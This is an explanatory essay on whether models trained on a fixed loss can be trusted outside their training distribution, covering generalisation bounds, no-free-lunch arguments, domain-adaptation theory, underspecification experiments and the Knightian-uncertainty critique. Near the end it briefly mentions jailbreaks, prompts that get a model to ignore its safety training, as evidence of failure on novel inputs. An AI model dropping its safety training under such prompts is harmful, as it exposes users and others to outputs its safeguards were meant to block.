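# Can supervised learning with a fixed loss function be trusted outside its training distribution?

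## Loss functions, training distributions and what it means to generalise

Supervised learning is a branch of machine learning that fits a model to examples that come with the right answers. Each example pairs an input, such as an email, with a target, such as "spam" or "not spam", and the trained model must predict the target for inputs that come without one. The textbook section *7.2 Supervised Learning Foundations* lists some typical uses, including detecting from heart rate and movement whether a smart watch's wearer is asleep, running or driving, forecasting which places will flood, and translating Swahili into Indonesian. Practitioners call the task regression when the target is a number and classification when it is one of a fixed set of categories.

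Fitting a model requires a loss function, a formula that measures error. It takes the model's output and the true target and returns a number, which is zero for a perfect output and higher for a worse one. The crudest version returns 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Models that output probabilities usually train on log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what occurred. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.1 if the model gave the true outcome a 90% chance, 4.6 if it gave it a 1% chance, and infinite if it ruled it out.

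Two averages of the loss matter, and von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, write them roughly as follows, for a model f, a loss ℓ and n training examples:

Expected loss: R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ]

Training average: R_emp(f) = (1/n) · [ ℓ(f(X₁), Y₁) + … + ℓ(f(Xₙ), Yₙ) ]

The E stands for an average over every pair of input X and target Y that the training distribution could produce, weighted by probability. The training distribution is the assumed source of the training examples. Nobody knows this distribution, so nobody can compute the expected loss, but the training average can be computed from the examples, which are a sample from it. The standard method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), is therefore to choose the model with the lowest training average and hope that its expected loss is low too.

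### A small classifier

The same textbook tabulates what a fictional user of a discussion website did with 18 articles. The four inputs are whether the user knows the author, whether the article starts a new thread or follows up an old one, whether it is long or short, and whether the user saw it at home or at work. The target is whether the user read the article or skipped it, and the user read nine and skipped nine.

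A companion section, *7.3 Basic Models for Supervised Learning*, fits a model to this table. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and squashes the sum s into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The weights start out random. Gradient descent, the training procedure, then compares the model's predictions with what the reader did and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the log loss. After about 3,000 such steps it arrives at something close to this:

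Probability of reading = sigmoid(−8 + 7·Short + 3·New + 3·Known)

Each word equals 1 if it is true of the article and 0 otherwise. A short article in a new thread by an unknown author scores 2, which gives an 88% chance of being read. A long article in a new thread by a known author scores −2, which gives a 12% chance. With the cut-off at 50%, the model classifies all 18 articles correctly. Its average log loss is about 0.09, compared with 0.69 for a model that always predicts 50%.

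Training set only the weights. A person had already chosen the log loss, the 18 articles, the four inputs, the step size and the weighted-sum form of the model. That form limits what the model can learn. If the reader liked only short articles in new threads and long ones in old threads, no weights would fit those preferences. Training also cannot change the loss. If missing an article is much worse for this reader than wasting time on one, the weights won't reflect that, because log loss penalises the two errors equally.

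The table also has two articles with no recorded action. One is a short follow-up by an unknown author, seen at home, and it matches a training article on all four inputs. The other is a long article in a new thread by an unknown author, seen at work, a combination not found among the 18 training articles. The model still gives it less than a 1% chance. That answer comes partly from the data and partly from the inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit equally well. The no-free-lunch theorems show that some such bias is unavoidable.

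The choice of loss can matter more at some inputs than at others. In a second toy problem from the textbook, seven data points each pair an input with an output, and the inputs run from 0.7 to 3.9. Six of the points lie roughly along a line and the seventh is far above it. The textbook fits three straight lines to all seven points, one minimising the average absolute error, one the average squared error and one the single largest error. For inputs between 1 and 3, their predictions differ by at most 1.5. At an input of 5, outside the range of the data, the predictions are about 2.8, 6.1 and 7.1 respectively.

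### The guarantee for new examples

Statistical learning theory offers a guarantee when the training examples and the new ones are independent draws from the same distribution, and there are enough training examples for the size of the model class. With high probability, the average training loss is then close to the expected loss for every model in the class at once. The guarantee has to cover every model because the learner picks one after looking at the data, and could otherwise pick one whose training loss is low only by chance.

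A version that Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves for classes with finitely many models allows some arithmetic. If there are M models and n examples, then with probability 1 − δ the true and the training error rates differ by at most

√[ (ln 2M + ln 1/δ) / 2n ]

There are 65,536 possible yes-or-no rules for four yes-or-no inputs. With 18 training examples and 95% confidence, a rule's error rate on those examples can differ from its error rate on new cases from the same distribution by up to 0.64, so a perfect score on those examples guarantees very little. With 10,000 examples, the maximum difference falls below 0.03.

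The theorem needs no assumption about the distribution, but it concerns only the gap between the error rates on training and new examples, not how high those rates are. A model that is wrong on 40% of the training examples and 41% of the new ones generalises very well in the technical sense that von Luxburg and Schölkopf use. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) argues more generally that a suitably small model class rules out substantial overfitting (doing much worse on fresh data than on the training data), but does not guarantee that any model in the class fits the training data. Zhao explains that bounds based on counting parameters also become vacuous when the parameters far outnumber the examples, as they do in many large neural networks in use that still do well on natural data.

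Independence can fail even when nothing changes over time. In drug discovery, an example from von Luxburg and Schölkopf, chemists select by hand the few compounds they can afford to test, so the labelled compounds are not a random sample of any population. Distribution shift violates the other assumption, that the distribution stays the same, because the source of the data has changed. An unfamiliar input is not enough to show such a change, since the unrecorded long article could easily have come from the same reader with the same habits.

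Zhao writes the expected loss in use as the expected loss on the training distribution plus a term for the change in distribution. More examples from the training distribution improve the estimate of the first term but do not limit the second. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the ability to do the intended task well on inputs from the shifted distribution. It is a different property from a small gap between two average losses over the training distribution.

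### Three kinds of shift

The textbook section *4.9. Environment and Distribution Shift* sorts shifts by what changes and what stays put.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. For example, a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs might be given cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the image looks little like the training photographs.

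In label shift, the frequencies of the classes change, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Diagnosis is the standard example, since diseases cause symptoms. If a disease becomes ten times as common, its symptoms stay the same, but a patient who shows them is much more likely to have it. A model trained before the outbreak will therefore give probabilities that are too low.

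In concept shift, the relation between input and target changes. Names for soft drinks vary across the United States, so a system that learned the right word for a drink in one region will use the wrong word for the same drink in another.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large pretrained models, uses the same three categories, so the scheme is still used beyond the small classifiers that usually illustrate it. Naming a shift does not solve it, and Zhao warns that the most common mistake is to name one without checking that the supposedly stable part is stable. Some assumption of stability is necessary. If the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped overnight and the pictures stayed the same, nothing in the pictures would reveal the swap. And if the new source produces a kind of input that the old one never did, the old labels are compatible with any answer for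 that input, unless something connects it to the old inputs.

### Text as its own answer key

Training a large language model begins with next-token prediction, in which the model predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) from those before it. The sentence "the cat sat down" yields the input "the" with the target "cat", then "the cat" with the target "sat". The targets come from the text itself rather than from human labels, so lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) call the method self-supervised. It counts as supervised learning here because it has an input, a correct target and a loss that does not change during training. That loss is log loss averaged over the tokens of a text, and *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes this as the fundamental training objective of modern language models. Supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further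 on example answers, usually keeps the same loss.

The assumption of independent draws does not carry over neatly from the 18 articles, because neighbouring tokens depend on each other. It can hold at best between whole documents.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the learner acts and then receives a reward, without being told what the correct action would have been. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the reward may be late, sparse or noisy, and that the learner's actions affect the data it sees next. For a language model, the action is a piece of text. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), the model writes a whole answer, a reward function scores it 0 or 1, and training raises the expected score of its answers.

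Supervised learning and reinforcement learning differ in where their training examples come from. In supervised learning, the training distribution stays the same however badly the model does, while in reinforcement learning it changes with the model. Both can have a fixed objective, since developers can write a reward function in advance just as they can a loss function. Some methods combine the two approaches. The Self-Taught Reasoner, an algorithm in the same paper, has the model write answers, discards those with zero reward, trains the model on the rest by ordinary next-token prediction, and then repeats the process.

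### What "trust" could mean

People who disagree about whether a model deserves trust outside its training distribution are sometimes asking for different things.

One is a proved guarantee, like the theorem above. It is only as reliable as its assumptions, and a guarantee under distribution shift has to replace "same distribution" with another assumption that is both true and strong enough to be useful.

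Another reason to trust a model is a good average record on test examples. Most confidence in working systems rests on this record, which also depends on where the examples came from. *4.9. Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars on images from a game engine. The detector worked very well on test images from the same engine but failed disastrously in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned to recognise that texture.

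The most demanding criterion is a bound on the worst case, which Zhao defines as the model's largest expected loss in any of a family of environments. Somebody must choose that family. If it is too wide, it includes environments with arbitrary labels and no model can succeed, but if it is too narrow, it may omit the shift that actually happens. A low average error does not rule out a high error in one environment. A diagnostic model that errs on 1% of patients overall might err on every patient at one clinic, if that clinic treats only 1% of them. How much this matters depends on the use. *Chapter 7 Supervised Machine Learning* gives the example of a smart watch, for which a good guess may be enough when it offers to track a run, but which has to be reliable when it calls an ambulance.

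The question is whether a low value of a loss chosen before training justifies trust, in any of these senses, on inputs that don't resemble the training data. One answer is that it does not, because an open-ended environment keeps producing situations that nobody could have listed in advance, and no preset objective will keep fitting them. The opposing answer is that a well-chosen objective, above all log loss on very broad data, can produce models that cope with many situations they never met in training. Ebtekar and colleagues support at least the possibility of such breadth. They describe an ideal predictor, impossible to compute in full, that a rival can outperform only to the extent that the rival has information about the data built in. They see some evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate this ideal. The two answers are hard to test against each other because a model's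 failure on shifted data may come from the loss, the training data, or the learner's bias towards some solutions over others that fit those data equally well.

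## Why a low training loss does not settle what happens on new inputs

A model can match its training examples perfectly without having learned the rule behind them. Zhao illustrates this with addition modulo 5, in which totals of 5 or more drop by 5. The training examples are 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A model that has learned the rule and a model that has only stored these three answers in a table both have a training loss of zero. Given 2 + 4, the first answers 1, but the second could answer anything. Distribution shift plays no part in this, because the whole task is a table of 25 sums and training covered only three of them.

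A network can even move from one kind of solution to the other during a single training run. In a phenomenon called grokking, it fits the training sums early but does badly on sums it wasn't trained on until many more training steps have passed. The training loss is already close to zero before this change, so anyone watching only the loss would miss it.

### The counting argument

The no-free-lunch theorems generalise the point. Ebtekar and colleagues use a version that needs only counting. Take a task with n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and suppose the learner has seen the correct output for m of the inputs. Then:

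- exactly k^(n−m) functions agree with everything the learner has seen;
- for any unseen input and any output, exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions give that output for that input.

To prove this, we can treat a function as one choice of output for each input. The observations fix m of the choices and leave n − m free, with k options each, so k^(n−m) functions fit the observations. Fixing the output for one more input leaves k^(n−m−1) of these functions, whichever output we choose. Each possible output for that input is therefore correct for exactly one in k of the functions that fit the observations.

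A learner is a procedure that turns observations into predictions. Its prediction for a new input is the same whichever of the functions that fit the observations is the true one. If there are k possible outputs, that prediction is right for one in k of these functions and wrong for the rest, whether the learner fits the observations perfectly or ignores them. This argument applies to error rates. Under squared error, a guess near the middle of the range does better on average than a guess at the edge, but that advantage does not come from the observations.

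Ebtekar and colleagues work through a case with n = k = 19, where inputs and outputs are the numbers 0 to 18 and arithmetic is modulo 19. The learner sees f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). There are 19^16 functions that fit, about 288 quintillion, and exactly 19^15 of them give each possible answer. Most people would guess f(x) = x, so that f(0) = 0. But this cubic fits the three observations just as well:

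f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so the cubic equals x at all three. At 0 the product is −352, which is 9 modulo 19.

Class size alone does not rule out the cubic. A small class of functions is less prone to overfitting, and this arithmetic has only 361 straight lines but 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. However, the cubic also belongs to a class of 361, the functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. That class looks contrived because its first two terms come from a cubic built to fit the data. But if somebody had written it down beforehand, it would have the same learning-theory guarantee as the class of lines, because the guarantee for finite classes depends only on the number of functions in the class. If the truth is the line or the cubic, the class that contains it does well and the other does badly. Preferring a low degree does not always help either,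 since rounding down to a multiple of ten is a simple operation that low-degree polynomials fit very badly.

Testing on held-out examples does not avoid the theorem either. Suppose someone draws functions at random from those that fit the training data until one also fits a held-out set. That function is correct on the training and held-out inputs, but its outputs on all other inputs are still random.

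All of this is consistent with the guarantee for new examples from the same distribution. That guarantee requires a small class of functions, and any given small class fits even the training data poorly for most possible target functions.

### Learning from past problems

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a learner with no initial preference for simple functions cannot acquire one from experience, even if simple functions have worked on thousands of earlier problems. If there are N problems and the learner has seen the complete solutions to the first m, we can number the possible solutions and treat the whole list as a single function from problem number to solution number. The same counting argument applies to this function, so every possible solution to the next problem fits the earlier solutions equally well.

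They apply this to a toy model of evolution. An infinite population of creatures is born, each computing a fixed function on the 19 numbers. Each day brings one input x, and only the creatures that output x survive. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors are right on those three. If the first generation was an even mix of all possible functions, only one in 19 of the remaining creatures will survive a new input on day four, which is no better than chance. Selection helps on new inputs only if the first generation already contained more of some functions than others.

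These results give every function equal weight, and nearly all of the 288 quintillion functions are patternless lists of numbers. We don't expect the world to be like that, so the theorem is no reason to expect machine learning to fail. It does show that when a learner does well on inputs it has not seen, the data and the low loss cannot be the whole reason, because a learner with the same data and the same loss could still fail on those inputs.

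### A bound with one term that nobody can check

The best-known guarantee under distribution shift is from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns classifiers with two possible answers, chosen from some class such as all linear classifiers. For every classifier h in the class,

error of h on the new distribution ≤ error of h on the old distribution + ½d + λ

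Their example is a spam filter that developers train on current users' email and then give to a new user. The first term is the filter's error on that email, which the developers can estimate from labelled messages.

The second term involves d, the distance between the two streams of email. Any two filters in the class disagree on some fraction of the messages in each stream, and d is twice the largest difference between those two fractions, over all pairs of filters. The developers can estimate d without knowing which messages are spam, by training another classifier to tell the two streams apart. The less accurate the best such classifier is, the smaller d is. Finding the best one usually takes too much computation, so in practice the estimate is approximate.

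The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the lowest sum of errors on the old and new distributions that any one filter in the class achieves. It is small if a single filter would suit both the current users and the new one.

To prove the bound, let h* be the filter with the lowest total error on the old and new email. Wherever h is wrong on the new email, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so the error of h is at most the error of h* plus their rate of disagreement. That rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on the old email. On the old email, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their errors. The error of h on the new email is therefore at most its error on the old email, plus ½d, plus the two errors of h*, which together are λ.

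Calculating λ requires correct labels for the new user's email, which the developers don't have. If they had enough of those labels, they could measure the filter's error directly and would not need the bound. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds a similar term in the bounds it reviews and calls it "nonestimable". *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) says that λ is usually intractable to compute and makes the bound very loose, and replaces it with the distance between the two distributions' correct labelling rules. This distance is easier to interpret, but measuring it also requires the new labels.

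*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that even a cleverer algorithm could not do without the assumption that λ is small. In a version of the paper's example with numbers filled in, 2,000 points on a line are numbered from 0 to 1,999. The labelled examples come only from the odd points, and every label is 0. The new inputs come only from the even points. The class consists of rules that answer 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it.

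The two sets of points interleave so closely that ½d is only 0.001. The learner answers 0 everywhere and makes no errors on the odd points. If the even points are also labelled 0, then λ is 0, and the bound correctly limits the error on the new inputs to 0.1%. If the even points are all labelled 1, then λ is 0.999, the bound is 100%, and the learner is wrong on every new input. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so whatever it answers, its error rates in the two cases add up to 1, and in one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

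The usual assumption of covariate shift, that the correct answer for any given input stays the same, does not help because it holds in both cases, as no input occurs in both sets. The impossibility results also cover the opposite situation, where λ is small but the distance is large. Without labels from the new distribution, a guarantee requires both λ and the distance to be small.

Methods that use the unlabelled new inputs can therefore backfire. One method gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, and all the new inputs lie above 0.9. The best single cut-off on the training data is 0.7, so ordinary training predicts 0 for every new input. Reweighting concentrates on the training examples above 0.9 and predicts 1. If the new labels are all 1,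 reweighting corrects every prediction, but if they are all 0, it makes every prediction wrong. Another method trains the model to ignore any feature that reveals which distribution an input came from. This reduces the distance between the two distributions, but Zhao warns that it can raise λ, because those features may also help predict the right answer.

### When unlimited data would not be enough

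The errors discussed so far arise because the learner has seen too few inputs. But a learner can make errors even when it has seen every possible input many times.

A model trained to detect cancer from MRI scans can fit every training label if it is flexible enough, because no two scans in a real data set are likely to be identical. With unlimited data, though, identical scans would recur, and they would not always have the same label, because a scan does not contain enough information to determine whether the patient has cancer. The best a model can do is learn how often patients with a given scan have cancer. If the figure for one scan is 40% at the hospital that supplied the training data, the yes-or-no answer with the lowest expected error is "no cancer", which is wrong for 40% of those patients.

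Now suppose a clinic with higher-risk patients uses the model, and the figure for the same scan there is 70%. Answering "no" is now wrong 70% of the time, when "yes" would be wrong only 30% of the time. A model that gives probabilities has the same problem, since it will still report 40%. Training it on more scans from the first hospital would only bring its estimate closer to 40%. If the mix of scans is the same in both places, the distance in the bound is zero, and only λ reflects the problem.

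Unlimited data would solve the problem in tasks like modular addition, where the input determines the answer and the model could in principle see every possible input. In many practical tasks, as with the scans, the input does not determine the answer. The problem can also arise when no two inputs are identical, because every real model treats some different images alike. If cancer becomes more or less common within such a group of images, the model's answers for the whole group will be inaccurate.

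### Identical training, different models

The theorems show what could happen. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested how much the choice between equally good solutions matters in practice. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. They trained the same model repeatedly, changing only something arbitrary, usually the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. They then compared the copies on stress tests, which use inputs that differ from the training data in some specific way.

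The main experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It also used 30 fine-tuned copies of BiT, a bigger classifier with much more training data. The stress tests were ImageNet photographs with heavy artificial damage, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the copies' average accuracy, with the standard deviation between them in brackets, in percentage points.

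| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies had nearly the same scores on the ordinary test, but the spread in their scores was over 20 times as large on pixelated images. A copy's score on the ordinary test did little to predict its score on damaged images. On ObjectNet, the copies had similar accuracies but made different mistakes. Two copies gave different answers for 51% of the images, compared with 25% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

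The table also shows the limits of this explanation. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 56 points on average, and the copies varied by only a few points around that average. Most of the drop must therefore come from something the copies shared, such as the training photographs, the loss or the design of the network. Changing the seed is a weak test, as D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge, because it reaches only a few of the solutions that fit the training data.

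The same pattern appeared in language models. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. All 100 models matched human scores about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. They then checked whether the models rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some models relied on the stereotype much more than others.

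The medical results were mixed. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease differed more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. For a model that classifies skin conditions, the variation exceeded what chance would explain in only one of four skin types, and only slightly.

One example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that people stay infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. A growth rate of 0.3 a day fits both β = 0.4 with D = 10 and β = 0.8 with D = 2. The first pair implies that about 40% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 8%. A loss computed on the early case counts cannot distinguish between the pairs without other information, such as a doctor's knowledge of how long patients stay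 infectious.

These models are old, but later work has found the same ambiguity elsewhere. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, studied methods that adjust a trained image classifier to new, unlabelled images by making its predictions more confident. These methods minimise a preset objective, as ordinary supervised training does, but without labels. Five runs that differed only in the random seed ended with nearly equal objective values, between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracy on blurred images ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest objective value had the second-lowest accuracy.

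Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, found that language models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at greater length could keep improving on unfamiliar mathematical topics after their accuracy on familiar ones had levelled off. They argue that longer reasoning changes which solution training selects among those that fit the training data equally well. In a toy version of their argument, a model learns a rule on the numbers 0, 1 and 2 from two examples, 0 goes to 1 and 1 goes to 2, and the loss permits any answer for 2. But if the model has to produce its answers by applying a single step twice, 2 must go to 0. This restriction leads the model to the true rule if that rule is a cycle, but prevents the model from learning it if 2 actually stays at 2.

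### The bias towards simple functions

The inductive bias determines which solution training finds among all those that fit the data. It comes from the design of the network, the starting weights, the training procedure and any penalty on large weights. Some evidence suggests that in neural networks it favours simple functions. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) that, in wide networks of a basic type, functions that a much narrower network could also compute take up a disproportionate share of the possible weight settings. Drawing weights at random until they fit the data will therefore tend to give one of these simpler functions. Ebtekar and colleagues note that it is not yet known whether this extends to everything a short program can compute, or what it means for practical training methods.

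"Simple" also needs a definition. The usual measure is the length of the shortest description, but that depends on the language used, and any preference is a preference for simplicity in some language. Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring whatever is easy to reach from the information the learner already has, which is the idea behind their ideal predictor, Solomonoff induction.

A bias of this kind helps when the true rule is simpler than the alternatives. Zhao explains grokking this way. The rule for modular addition is one operation that works for every pair, while a table needs a separate entry for each. Once the network fits the training sums, the loss has little further effect on the weights, but a penalty on large weights still acts on them and can slowly move the network from the table to the rule.

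The same bias does harm when something simpler than the rule also fits the training data. Zhao gives a model with two features. The core feature determines the label everywhere, while the shortcut matches the label with a probability that varies from place to place. If the shortcut always matches in the training data, a classifier can use either feature and have zero loss, so the learner's bias determines which one it uses. If the shortcut is easier to learn, training will probably settle on it, and the classifier will be wrong on 90% of inputs in a place where the shortcut matches only 10% of the time.

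In other cases, using the shortcut does lower the loss. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. A doctor may have made the mark because of something the photograph doesn't show, so the ink carries information that the rest of the image lacks. A model that ignored the ink would have a higher loss on such data, no matter how much data there was. A different random seed or a better inductive bias would therefore not fix the problem. Training on photographs without ink might fix it, and so might a loss designed to avoid shortcuts, though such losses generally need training data from several sources, with the shortcut more reliable in some than in others.

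### No method works without assumptions

A low training loss is therefore not enough to justify trust on new inputs. These results are not a reason to replace a fixed loss, however, because they apply to the alternatives too. The counting argument covers any procedure that turns observations into predictions, including one that revises its own loss, and the impossibility theorems cover every algorithm that lacks labels from the new distribution. An argument that fixed losses are especially untrustworthy needs a reason that does not apply equally to the alternatives. Anyone who relies on a low training loss still has to state which assumption about the new inputs makes that loss informative.

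Some assumptions are easier to check than others. Zhao describes algorithms that compare the unlabelled new inputs with the training data and may return no predictions if the two look too different. The most direct check is to label a random sample of the new inputs. For a single model chosen in advance, 1,000 labelled examples are enough to estimate its error rate on the new distribution to within about four percentage points, with 95% confidence. This requires no assumption about how the new distribution relates to the old one, but the estimate holds only until the distribution changes again.

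## The argument that a preset objective fails in an open-ended world

Testing a model on a labelled sample of new inputs can show how well it performs on the kinds of input that have already arrived, but not on kinds nobody has thought of yet. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that machine learning has largely overlooked this problem. They call it Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished uncertainty from risk in 1921. Roulette involves risk, because we can list the outcomes and give each one a probability. Under Knightian uncertainty we can't, often because nobody has thought of the outcome that matters. Lehman and colleagues quote an example from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Before the wheel existed, nobody could have given a probability for its invention, because thinking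 of the event would have meant inventing the wheel.

Applied to supervised learning, the argument has three premises:

1. The world keeps producing situations that nobody could have listed in advance or given a probability.
2. A loss chosen in advance, averaged over data collected in advance, scores a model only on situations that somebody anticipated.
3. Lowering that loss puts no pressure on the model to handle any other situation, and may make it handle them worse.

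If all three are true, a low loss gives us no reason to trust a model in situations nobody anticipated. Lehman and colleagues aim most of their criticism at reinforcement learning, which usually assumes that a model will be trained and used in the same unchanging environment, but they say much of it also applies to supervised learning. Replacing the loss with a reward would therefore not answer their criticism.

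### How evolution handles surprises

Most developers follow a strategy that Lehman and colleagues call anticipate-and-train. They collect a wide range of problems, add whatever else they can imagine going wrong, train a single model on all of it and release the model into a changing world. Evolution works by diversify-and-filter instead. Many lineages live in different ways at once, and unforeseen events kill off those that can't cope. The survivors' adaptations then create new surprises for other species. Evolution can also change any part of an animal's design, including how it learns.

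The main evidence for this strategy is that organisms can thrive in places their ancestors never saw. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels from Europe reached the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks. They spread quickly, outcompeted native species and clogged water intake pipes.

However, zebra mussels are famous because they succeeded, and we rarely hear about species that arrived somewhere new and died. Trilobites, another of the paper's examples, lasted for over 200 million years but went extinct when better-adapted species, such as early jawed fish, appeared. Diversify-and-filter also needs failures to learn from, which is a serious drawback for cars on public roads.

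Surviving past surprises doesn't guarantee surviving the next one, as Ebtekar and colleagues showed with their toy model of evolution. Lehman and colleagues appeal to the Lindy effect, the idea that something that has lasted a long time will probably last longer. They are assuming that future surprises will resemble past ones in some way. That may well be true, but a developer who trains on a fixed loss can make the same assumption.

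One of the paper's own proposals would not even change the loss function. Developers could sort a language model's training text by date, train several competing models on it and drop those that do badly on later text, using log loss to score the models throughout.

### The driving example in late 2026

In January 2025, Lehman and colleagues found it hard to imagine that a self-driving system trained only on American data would work in the United Kingdom without further training, although human drivers regularly manage the switch.

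London has had a public robotaxi service since 3 September 2026, but it doesn't test this claim. Uber runs it with Wayve, a British company, so there is no reason to think the system was trained only on American roads. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*, the cars still carry safety drivers, and the companies are authorised to run 15 supervised vehicles. The American company Waymo had planned to start a London service in September, but Popa (2026), in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*, reported on 15 September that it had no permit yet. Even a successful launch would prove little unless Waymo had kept British driving data out of its training.

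Driving on the left in Britain is also a poor example of Knightian uncertainty, because developers know about it and can prepare for it, just as human visitors know about it before they rent a car. A better example from the paper is that some self-driving cars have faltered when they encountered a trailer carrying traffic lights, because they didn't recognize the lights as cargo. Few developers would think of that beforehand, but once a car has made the mistake, they can train for it.

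### Whether everything has a probability

The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction. In the passage that Lehman and colleagues quote, he says we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event.

A language model nearly fits that description. It gives every token some probability at every step, so it gives some probability to every possible text, including one that describes a machine nobody has built. Log loss encourages this by heavily penalizing a model for ruling out something that then occurs.

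Friedman may be right that we can always assign probabilities, but the argument against preset objectives requires only the weaker claim that some of those probabilities have no reliable basis. Lehman and colleagues point out that a neural network will return a probability for any input, and that no theory implies this probability will be sensible when the input is far from the training data. The counting argument supports their point.

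The paper illustrates this with an agent that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of their caps. The agent then encounters a new species whose measurements fall among those of the edible ones. The classifier labels it edible, but a sensible forager would leave it alone.

A preset loss can express some of that caution. Suppose a meal scores 1 point, a poisoning scores −10,000 and walking away scores 0. Eating is then worthwhile only if the chance of poison is below about 1 in 10,000, and nobody should be that confident about a new species. The agent would walk away if its probabilities reflected the novelty, but this is difficult to achieve because nothing about the two measurements looks unusual. Lehman and colleagues add that recognising a novel situation doesn't tell an agent how to handle it. Doing nothing is safe when the agent finds a strange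 mushroom, for example, but stopping suddenly on a motorway is dangerous.

### Data that nobody planned

The premise that a preset loss covers only anticipated situations is plausible for a small data set that somebody designed, but much less so for text from the internet. No developer foresaw most of what that text contains, and the loss scores the model on all of it, including many accounts of people dealing with things they had not expected.

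Lehman and colleagues accept that very broad data and large networks together capture a wide range of adaptive behaviour, which they call an incredible scientific and philosophical discovery. They also accept that models may learn something about Knightian uncertainty from reading about it. However, they claim that this works by a kind of interpolation between known cases, which is enough for ordinary situations but not for new kinds of situation.

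They cite failures in support, including invented references, agents that break down during long tasks, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Not all of these failures involve novelty. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right, with independent errors, will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time, even if every step is familiar. Jailbreaks are better evidence because people keep inventing new ones after training has finished.

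Some of the evidence is also out of date. The paper mentions ARC, a set of puzzles designed to resemble little in a model's training data, but notes that language models failed at it only "until recently". OpenAI's o3 model had achieved a high score on it in December 2024. Because o3 was trained with reinforcement learning as well as next-token prediction, the result doesn't show what prediction can do by itself. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that the failures of current models keep changing.

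The record of large models is also hard to use as a test because a critic can explain either result. If a model copes with a strange situation, the critic can say that its data must have covered something similar, and if it fails, that the situation was truly new. Settling the matter would require defining "truly new" before running the test. Lehman and colleagues describe formalising unknown unknowns as nearly paradoxical, and they leave a measure of robustness to such unknowns for future work.

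### Whether optimisation makes a model brittle

The loss doesn't directly reward a model for handling situations outside the training data, but it can do so indirectly. For example, a network can fit its training examples of modular addition by learning the general rule, which also works on sums it hasn't seen. How often this happens depends on the inductive bias and on how much the new situations have in common with the training data.

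The stronger claim is that optimisation makes a system more exposed to risks that its training leaves out. An aeroplane with just enough fuel to reach its destination is slightly cheaper to fly than one with a reserve. A flight planner trained in a simulator where nothing ever goes wrong will therefore learn to carry no reserve, which will improve its training score but make its real flights more dangerous. Lehman and colleagues give the mortgage crisis of 2007 as a real example. Lenders assumed that defaults on risky loans could not become highly correlated, optimised against models built on that assumption, and ended up with more of the risk that the models had left out.

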